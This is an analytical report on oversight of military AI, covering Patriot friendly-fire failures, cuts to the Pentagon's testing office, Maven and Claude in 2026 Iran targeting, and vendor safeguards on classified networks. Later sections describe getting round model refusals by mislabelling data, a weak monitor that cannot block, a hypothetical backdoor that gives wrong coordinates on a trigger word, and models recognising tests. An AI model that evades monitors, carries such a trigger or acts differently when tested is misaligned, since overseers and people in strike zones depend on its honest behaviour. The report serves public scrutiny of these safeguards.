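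1. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for a shot.
3. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor looked for the missile with its own radar, and found a US Navy F-18.

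The two incidents killed three airmen. In a third, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the battery had been mistakenly tracking the aircraft.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order, because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. A reprimand would also have made a fault in the system look like the officer's mistake.

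The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" because the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But it found that the radio system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown this many times, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot batteries also received too little information from other radars and headquarters. The Army had trained operators to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks, then deployed them where many friendly aircraft were flying.

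The board's figures show why that last point matters. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, compared with nine Iraqi missiles. Patriot fired on two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, but it made only 11 engagements in all, so 18% of them were against its own side. When real targets are this rare, a warning can be quite likely to be wrong even if the machine's error rate is very low. The same arithmetic applies to a program that searches a city of a million people for a few hundred fighters.

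Several of the board's members worked for defence contractors and its full report is classified, so by a strict standard the board was not independent. It was still blunt, and called for more operator control over the system, with new software, displays and training to support that control.

According to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more checks before a launch, and taught crews to question how the system had classified a target. The Air Force also began requiring batteries to get its permission before firing, and still did when he wrote in 2017. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still left the job before they became highly skilled. In tests of new software, crews kept making mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

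Hawley doubts that better training alone would be enough, because people are very bad at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene. A general told Hawley's laboratory that the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." For about 20 years, American missile defences had operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, Hawley writes, officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the controls. The directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment could easily be interpreted just as loosely.

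### The office Congress created in 1983

Until the 1980s, the US armed services largely judged their own weapons. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it no longer trusted them to do so. Soldiers in Vietnam had died with jammed M16 rifles, and the Army's new anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, was doing badly in trials. The Senate approved the new office by 91 votes to 5, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The director reports to the defence secretary and Congress, and the services have no authority over him. He cannot veto a weapon, but a major programme may not go into full production until he has reported on its tests.

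The office's first important case was the Sergeant York, a tank chassis with two guns and a radar that was supposed to find and track aircraft largely by itself. The Army wanted more than 600 of them. The new office oversaw realistic trials in 1985, and the gun did poorly. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

Congress gave the office responsibility for live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). James Burton, an Air Force colonel who had pressed for realistic tests of the Bradley, later wrote that the Army had wanted to shoot at vehicles with water in their fuel tanks. This is a different failure from the Army's treatment of Hawley, because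 a test without fuel can't produce evidence of fuel fires for officials to ignore.

### Who found the faults and who could fix them

| Fault | Who found it | Who could act | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire might set off older nuclear weapons on aircraft | Sandia's engineers, who warned formally in 1974 | The Pentagon and the Air Force | Almost 16 years to take the most worrying missile off alert |
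| Too little stood between allied crews and American bombs | Agnew, in late 1960 | The president | About a year and a half |
| Patriot's automatic mode endangered friendly aircraft | Army researchers before 1984, and Hawley again in 1992 | The Army | More than ten years after the 1992 warning, and only after three deaths |
| The friend-or-foe system was unreliable | Troops in training exercises | The armed services | Not fixed by the time the Defense Science Board reviewed it |
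| The Sergeant York did not work well enough | Early trials, then the new testing office | The defence secretary | A few months after the 1985 tests |

In every row, someone who worked for the government or one of its laboratories found the fault, including the discovery that a charred circuit board could arm a bomb. The record is therefore good reason to consult defence researchers about how a weapon might fail, and to believe their warnings.

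The record is much less flattering to the officials who received the warnings. Decisions came quickly from a president and a defence secretary who had no stake in the particular weapon, but slowly from the service that owned it and would have had to pay for the repair or admit that it had been using the weapon wrongly. The Air Force and the Army had plenty of expertise and could have consulted Peurifoy or Hawley at any time, which in a sense they did.

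A defender of the services could object that these warnings were picked in hindsight because they came true. Engineers warn about many things, and nobody has published a list of the warnings that the Army was right to ignore. Hawley admits that specialists like him can predict what kind of error will occur but not when or how often, and a general with a limited budget might reasonably want to know both. The cases are also famous because somebody exposed them, so they can't show how often the services fix faults quickly and without publicity.

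But the Army could easily have taken Hawley seriously in 1992 by keeping its original rule against using automatic mode around aircraft and not cutting the training. If senior officials struggle to tell good warnings from bad ones, they have even more reason to want a tester whose career doesn't depend on the weapon.

### The 2025 cut to the testing office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end contractor support within seven days. He put its senior civilian leaders on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.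 He expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year.

Before Hegseth's cuts, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official gave a lower figure of 82 civilians at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Even on the lower figure, Hegseth removed 63% of the civilian staff. The office later recovered to 45 civilian posts, but the group that covers land warfare, which had been cut from 19 posts to 4, recovered only to 5.

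The list of weapons that the office oversees also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). From 2021 to 2024 it had held between 237 and 266. Some programmes came off because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided that they no longer needed oversight. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), lists the Army's new rifle among those the office dropped. That choice is awkward because the office was created partly in response to the M16, an earlier Army rifle.

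Even with the shorter list, each civilian has more to do. The office used to have 2.5 programmes for every filled civilian post and now has nearly four for every authorised one. Staff told GAO they were overseeing more weapons, weapons in unfamiliar fields, or both. For about two months they lacked proper access to test data because a contractor managed it. They also lost some of their secure rooms for classified work.

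Hegseth's best argument is that a weapon held back for two more years of testing protects nobody during that time. He told an audience at the National War College in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A month later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) supported part of his complaint. It found that the Pentagon could test weapons faster and better if it copied leading companies, which test a product repeatedly as they develop it. Hawley had made a similar criticism. In his experience, serious testing of a new system comes so late that nobody can afford to redesign it.

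But both of these are reasons to bring testers in earlier, which requires more testers. By August 2026, the Pentagon and the services had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to the Warren letter. A risk also remains after the Pentagon decides to accept it, and the risk in Patriot's automatic mode fell on the aircrews who had to fly near it.

The savings are also small. The $300 million is 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon requested for 2027, and the Sergeant York alone wasted as much as the cuts would save in six years, even without adjusting for inflation. Hegseth has not shown that some of the office's work was redundant, though he may be right. In October 2025, Warren wrote that Hegseth had refused to give Congress the internal review. Congress then told the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of an appropriations law taking effect,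 but the office had not done so as of May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Critics suspect that the cut was retaliation for the testing office's decision to oversee the Golden Dome missile shield. An October letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren cites press reports of this, but no public document proves it. It is too early to say that the cut has harmed anyone. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. It did not identify a weapon that had, though such a fault would be harder to find with fewer testers.

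### Fewer people to test AI weapons

In December 2024, five months before the cut, the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. GAO did not separately examine how well the office has tested AI since then, but several of its findings are relevant. The reorganisation abolished the group that handled emerging technologies and another for missile defence and networks, although the office set up new units for cyber and space. Staff also reported gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare. Jamming is one of the main reasons for giving a drone autonomy, so a tester who does not understand it will struggle to predict how the drone will behave when it loses its link.

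A larger gap is the streamlined process the Pentagon uses to develop many newer weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on this fast track, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. The office's staff worry that the services could use the fast track to avoid realistic testing. Directive 3000.09 would still require operational testing of an autonomous weapon, but the service that wants the weapon could end up doing most of that testing without outside supervision, much as it would have before 1983.

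Quade himself was more positive, writing in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all the office's public annual reports, including this one, from the office's website, and staff now need a Pentagon identity card to open the collection. According to Defense News, an official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble the details in the reports into a profile of American weaknesses.

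That is a sensible worry about future reports, but a poor reason to withdraw old ones, because any competent foreign intelligence service will have saved them years ago. Voters and soldiers' families are the most likely to lose access. In mid-August the files were still on the site, with only the links removed, and POGO published its own links to them.

### What Congress has done about it

Congress first tried to protect the office in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to do his job. Warren and Norcross say Hegseth is not meeting this requirement. The word "enough" leaves him much discretion, much as "sufficient" and "appropriate" do in the directive on autonomous weapons.

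The fiscal 2027 bill is more specific. GAO had asked lawmakers to consider whether the office's deputy directors should again be senior executives, whether the office needs its own store of test data, and whether its legal mandate should cover the fast track. The old deputies ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped when they had to tell a general that his weapon had failed. The final bill from the U.S. House of Representatives has sections on the deputies and the test data. The House committee's June version also had a section on the deputies, and by December, after the office's annual reports had gone offline, negotiators had added "availability of annual reports" to its title. No section title in the bill's part on research and testing mentions the fast track, where many new weapons are likely to begin.

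## AI targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

Testers look for faults before a system reaches the troops. After that, the military's own safeguards are mostly the analysts who check targets, the lawyers who advise on them and the commanders who approve them. The American and Israeli war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is the most recent test of how they do their jobs when AI speeds up the work. On the first day of the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab.

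### What Maven and Claude did

The main AI system in the campaign was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon and which grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an officer can use it:

1. Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it from 179 sources in 2024.
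2. Image-recognition programs mark possible targets with a yellow box, and a person can confirm or correct the label.
3. The officer picks a target, and Maven compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The officer orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army also needs to know how often such a cell picks the wrong target. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms recognised a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. The algorithms have probably improved since. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using the system (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven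 Smart System*, 2026).

Claude was the language model inside Maven. The war began during the six months that President Trump had given the Pentagon to phase Claude out. Accounts of its role differ. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scanned and summarised documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

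These accounts may describe much the same work. If a model summarises 50 reports and the summary moves a building up the target list, the model has influenced the choice of target without creating one. But the difference matters to whoever checks the output. An officer can inspect a proposed target on a map, but he would have to read the reports himself to find what a summary left out.

### How fast the strikes came

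According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. They also cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

One of the two figures for the first day counts targets struck, and the other counts targets that the software generated and ranked. If both are right and describe the same targets, reviewers rejected almost none of the software's suggestions. But many of the targets struck may have come from lists that analysts drew up years earlier, or reporters may have used "generated" loosely. The number of suggestions that reviewers rejected would be a much better indicator of the quality of human review than the number of strikes.

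### The approvals before a strike

Since Directive 3000.09 does not appear to cover targeting software like Maven, the safeguards were the military's ordinary procedures for choosing targets. Former officials told Albergotti that for a fixed site such as a naval base, analysts usually add the site to a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers then check the site again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if something seems odd.

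A commander then decides whether to strike. He can first order "target vetting", an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. It was unclear whether Central Command had ordered the vetting.

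Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". None of the accounts of the campaign contradicts him. But CNN pointed out that while the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions, it sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

A human decision can also become a very small part of the targeting process. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with Palantir, that the company's software can automate the steps around a single human approval. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. This is evidence of what the software can do, but it does not show that anyone used it this way in Iran.

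### The school at Minab

A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on February 28. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children. A preliminary American inquiry found in March that the United States was responsible and had probably relied on outdated information.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. The school had playgrounds and brightly painted walls. But Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, still listed the building as a legitimate military target.

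The Pentagon had several chances to correct the mistake. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The Decoder also cites a report that the satellite imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall was already up, so the age of the imagery cannot fully explain the mistake.

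Shortly before the war, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's anonymous sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The warnings were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

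If this account is right, the automatic safeguard worked and the people with authority over it disregarded it. They may have done so because re-checking every old entry could have delayed the attack and lost them the advantage of surprise. But they could have left the unverified sites off the first day's list. A naval base does not move, so they could have struck it a few days later, after checking a recent photograph.

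### The investigation

The military normally reviews the damage from a notable strike in three stages. Officers finished the first two within a week, and these indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

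The Pentagon instead gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. A US official told Cohen that this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed someone with no part in the strike. That is a reasonable argument for an independent investigator, but the general sent an initial report in April to Central Command, which had carried out the strike and was still holding the report in July. The official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further study.

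One of Cohen's sources suspected that leaders had another reason to hold back the review, which was to avoid a repeat of what happened in 2025. A DIA review that year contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The findings reached the press, Hegseth and the White House were angry, and the agency's director later lost his job. Even if the source is wrong about the motive, analysts who remember the episode have a reason to be careful about what they write.

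On July 13, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Around the same time, Trump said in a television interview, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had complained that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly and work out later how to prevent them, according to Common Dreams.

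### AI's part in the strike

Many people suspected AI from the start. On March 12 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. In early accounts, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had built the target list.

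They were probably right about where the error began. The building's military label dated from when it was part of the base, and the wall went up before Project Maven started in 2017, so AI did not create the original mistake.

But AI could have contributed later in several ways, and the officials who spoke in March were commenting on an investigation that had barely begun. Maven might have displayed the old entry as a valid target or ranked it highly. Claude might have summarised a file on the base without mentioning how old it was. Or commanders might have skipped the warnings because the software let them plan so many strikes at once. None of these accounts confirms or rules out any of these possibilities, so it is too early to say that AI played no part, although it would be wrong to say that it chose the school.

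AI might also have saved the school. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This seems well worth doing, since a program can check 1,000 addresses without fatigue affecting the results. But commanders had reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had, and they could bypass this one too.

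### The September hearing

Witnesses warned Congress on September 16 that human approval might not be enough, because targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, Oliverio reported. The Pentagon's position, as Hegseth told the Senate, is that people still decide. Both could be true, because an officer can decide without having had time to check the information behind the decision.

The speed and scale of the strikes in Iran are not enough to show that militaries are in effect deferring to AI. Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026), about the rights groups' June brief, says they are, but people could have reviewed the targets at that pace. Giving 1,000 targets 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, which 14 reviewers could cover in a day if every desk was staffed around the clock. Analysts and lawyers had also looked at many of the fixed sites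 long before the war.

But at that pace, much depends on staffing. If the Pentagon handled 1,000 targets a day with a cell of 20 people, as few as in the exercises, working 12-hour shifts, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. That would have to cover finding the target, choosing a weapon and checking for a school. To judge between Hegseth and the witnesses, Congress would need to know how many people reviewed the first day's targets, how long they spent on each and how many they rejected. It could ask for these figures. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians.

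### Fewer lawyers and civilian-harm staff

Hegseth weakened the internal review before the war. In February 2025 he removed the judge advocates general of the Army and the Air Force, the most senior lawyers in those services, and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Judge advocates general lead the legal corps that advise commanders, though they do not approve individual targets themselves. The lawyers who advise commanders stayed in their posts, but one who sees a general fired for being an obstacle may well hesitate to tell a commander to take a building off the target list.

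The cuts to civilian-harm staff also began in early 2025. These specialists help commanders work out where civilians are and learn from strikes that kill them. In an April 2026 letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026), senators told Hegseth that he had reportedly overruled top military leaders to make the cuts. They said he had fired people at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and reduced civilian-harm staff at the combatant commands "by more than 90 percent". According to Just Security, the Defense Department's own report documents the loss of capacity. Just Security also cites reports of at least 1,700 civilian casualties in Iran.

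Some of the people affected were using AI to protect civilians. The center had used Maven to develop a tool that gave commands a fuller picture of the civilians around them, according to The Intercept (2026). It also built a prototype AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97% in an Army exercise. If these assessments can speed up as much as strikes do, the military need not choose between fast strikes and civilian assessments, but it does need people to build and use the tools.

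A full staff might still have missed the school, because the 2019 note never reached the people choosing targets and the wrong entry was in a DIA database. The shortage of skilled people also predates Hegseth's cuts. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs, though he said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Still, the cuts removed people whose job was to ask who was inside a building, shortly before the military began to strike hundreds of buildings a day. Kane and Chaudhry add that in May the Pentagon went from one AI supplier to eight on its most secret networks without a matching increase in legal staff or capacity to evaluate models.

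### What the case leaves unknown

The evidence from Minab most strongly supports the point that, as with Patriot, an internal check can find a problem and still fail if the warning goes to people who want to go ahead. This weakness has little to do with AI. If Cohen's sources are right, the commanders bypassed the warnings without needing anyone outside that group to agree. Bypassing them would have been harder under a rule that kept an old entry off the list until someone from another office cleared it.

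The case is much weaker evidence on whether AI makes such mistakes more common. One terrible error among 13,000 strikes does not give an error rate, and outsiders would need to know how many other strikes went wrong to compare this war with earlier ones. Even if Maven made each strike safer, the total harm could rise if there were more strikes. At an error rate of 1 in 500, 100 strikes a day would hit one wrong target every five days on average, while 1,000 strikes a day would hit two every day.

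Secrecy also keeps these answers from much of the military. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from the people involved in the strike, according to Cohen's sources, although the information could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. Some of the answers may not exist. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. If it kept no better records in Iran, even the full report on Minab may not show what part AI played.

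## What can be checked on a classified network

The Pentagon runs its most sensitive AI on classified networks, which are not connected to the public internet and are open only to people with security clearances. To check whether a limit is being followed there, an outsider needs either permission to enter or evidence released by someone with access. The AI companies that tried to set limits in 2026 had little access to these networks and received little evidence from them.

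### What Anthropic could see

In February 2026, people close to the contract talks disagreed about whether Anthropic could tell how the Pentagon used Claude. One source said Anthropic could tell and was confident that the Pentagon followed the company's usage policy, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. Another source doubted that Anthropic could see enough to know.

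The undisputed evidence in Judge Lin's court supports the doubter. Once Anthropic has delivered Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, it can neither see how the Pentagon uses the model nor shut it down. The model is static, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon can then test and install in place of the old one.

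The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, software that watches for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. In Claude Gov the second layer is much weaker. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that its monitor only gives each prompt a risk score and cannot block anything, and that Anthropic cannot read the scores. The third layer, which included the two red lines, was purely contractual.

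Anthropic therefore could not directly check whether the Pentagon had crossed a red line. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the strike that killed the schoolchildren in Iran, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

An inspector with a clearance could still use the risk scores to review the riskiest prompts first, without Anthropic seeing any of them. But the court record does not show whether anyone at the Pentagon reads the scores.

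### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Hegseth announced his measures against Anthropic. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI's safeguards therefore now matter more in practice than Anthropic's.

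In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company sets out Anthropic's two red lines and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It relies on four safeguards:

- Contract language. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", with some stated limits.
- Location. The models run only in the cloud, meaning in data centres, and not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone.
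- A safety stack. OpenAI keeps control of the safety software that runs with the model, including classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
- Cleared staff. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and its safety researchers stay involved.

OpenAI says this design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic could not have said that about Claude Gov.

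The contract language is the weakest of the four safeguards. It bars the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, so the Pentagon could still have considerable freedom to use the models this way. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI seems to treat obeying the law as a sufficient safeguard, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about uses that might be lawful.

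OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. The published passage gives the date of the 2023 directive only in a sentence about testing. The words about human control are undated, so a government lawyer could argue that they mean whatever the policy requires at the time. Trump has since ordered Hegseth to update the directive, so the question may well come up.

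The limit on location is stronger. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre, so OpenAI's models could not steer it. But a model in a data centre could still pick 40 targets and send their coordinates to drones that run simpler software onboard. OpenAI could prevent that only if its classifiers or staff detected it.

### The charge of "safety theater"

In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He argued that a model cannot determine whether a person will review its answer, or whether its data concerns Americans or foreigners. He also argued that users can get round a refusal fairly easily, sometimes just by "misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing".

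Suppose an analyst uploads a million phone locations and labels them as coming from abroad when the phones are really in Ohio. The label won't show this, and the analyst can hide it completely by removing or disguising the coordinates. If the model accepts the label, a classifier that reads the same text probably will too.

In its February 28 post, OpenAI claimed that its agreement had stronger safeguards than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's, because other laboratories had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's findings about Claude Gov largely support this. Amodei's 20% figure was an impression, not a measurement, but even if it were right, it would be an improvement on a monitor that could block nothing. OpenAI's cleared engineers might also learn things that a classifier cannot detect, such as where a set of data came from,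 but only if someone tells them.

Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei apologised for the memo after it leaked. Some people who sympathised with Anthropic had criticised it. His technical objection still seems right, but it applies at least as strongly to a red line that exists only on paper.

Within days, on March 2, OpenAI amended its terms to say that the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use its models for domestic surveillance, and that the ban covers "deliberate tracking" of Americans with purchased personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need "a follow-on modification" to use the models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The clause on purchased data addresses the example that worried Amodei most. But The Decoder recounts that lawyers told the Financial Times that "intentionally" and "deliberate" might permit surveillance that the government called incidental. A search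 for one foreign agent could collect the records of 100,000 Americans even if no one had set out to track them.

That week Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", with three months set aside to settle technical details. OpenAI had already told the public it was "confident" its models could not power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It may have been right, but it said this before it had finished designing the safeguards.

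In July OpenAI restated its three red lines as company principles. It also said companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Contracts that outsiders cannot read

The public can check very little of this against the contract. The Intercept sued for the AI companies' Pentagon contracts and obtained more than 400 pages. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may have one.

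One of the documents called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman said no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

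A targeting officer needs a model that will discuss air strikes, so a low refusal rate is not in itself cause for alarm. The more important question is which requests the model should still refuse, and outsiders cannot learn that from a redacted page. In this case they could not even establish which text the two sides had signed. Contract terms may bind the Pentagon, but the public needs other evidence that the Pentagon complies with them.

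### Tests before fielding

Testing is the most familiar way to get such evidence. In the Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model, evaluators compare its answers with set baselines and with what people would say. These tests can find common errors, such as often confusing ambulances with troop carriers, but are much worse at ruling out rare ones.

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect record would come up only 5% of the time:

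(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies it to 13,000 uses, the number of American strikes in the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

| Trials with no failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures that rate would mean in 13,000 uses |
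|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1 or 2 |

The true failure rate could be far lower than the bound. But 300 trials without a failure are not enough to show that a weapon is 99.9% reliable, so an official who claims that figure after watching them is relying on something else. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

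A source close to the February talks asked Axios whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour might be catastrophic enough to rule out a use. Testers would need about three million trials without such behaviour to show that the chance was no higher than that. The Pentagon's 1968 standard for nuclear accidents was also one in a million, but Sandia's engineers did not need millions of trials to show that a bomb met it, because they understood how each part would fail. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so its testers have to rely much more on counting failures in repeated trials.

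Errors are easier to count in some systems than in others. A computer can send a model 30,000 prompts in a day, but someone who knows the right answers has to mark the responses. If an analyst needs five minutes for each one, the job takes 2,500 hours, or about a month for 15 analysts. That might just meet Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days of their release, but flying a drone 30,000 times would take too long. Each new version of Claude is also a newly trained model, so a perfect record for the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

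The trials must also be independent. If testers photograph ten tanks from 30 angles each, the 300 pictures may give little more information than ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 26%.

Random trials are bad at finding a hidden fault. If someone trained a model to give wrong coordinates whenever a prompt named a certain port, testers could run 30,000 prompts that didn't mention the port and see nothing wrong. This risk gives some support to the Pentagon's fear of a "poisoned" update, but it applies equally to models from suppliers the Pentagon trusts, since an intruder or a careless engineer could introduce the same fault.

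### Why a good test record may not last

The rule of three applies only if the battlefield resembles the trials. Maven's software reportedly recognised tanks only half as often in snow as in good weather, so desert trials, however many, would have been a poor guide to its performance in a northern winter. Testers can add snow to the trials once they think of it, but it is harder to allow for an enemy who is looking for the system's mistakes. If one paint pattern in 10,000 fools a drone, testers trying patterns at random will almost never find it, but an enemy who finds it can paint every vehicle that way.

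Some language models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Testers can therefore no longer assume that such a model would behave the same on a real network, although this does not establish that it would behave worse.

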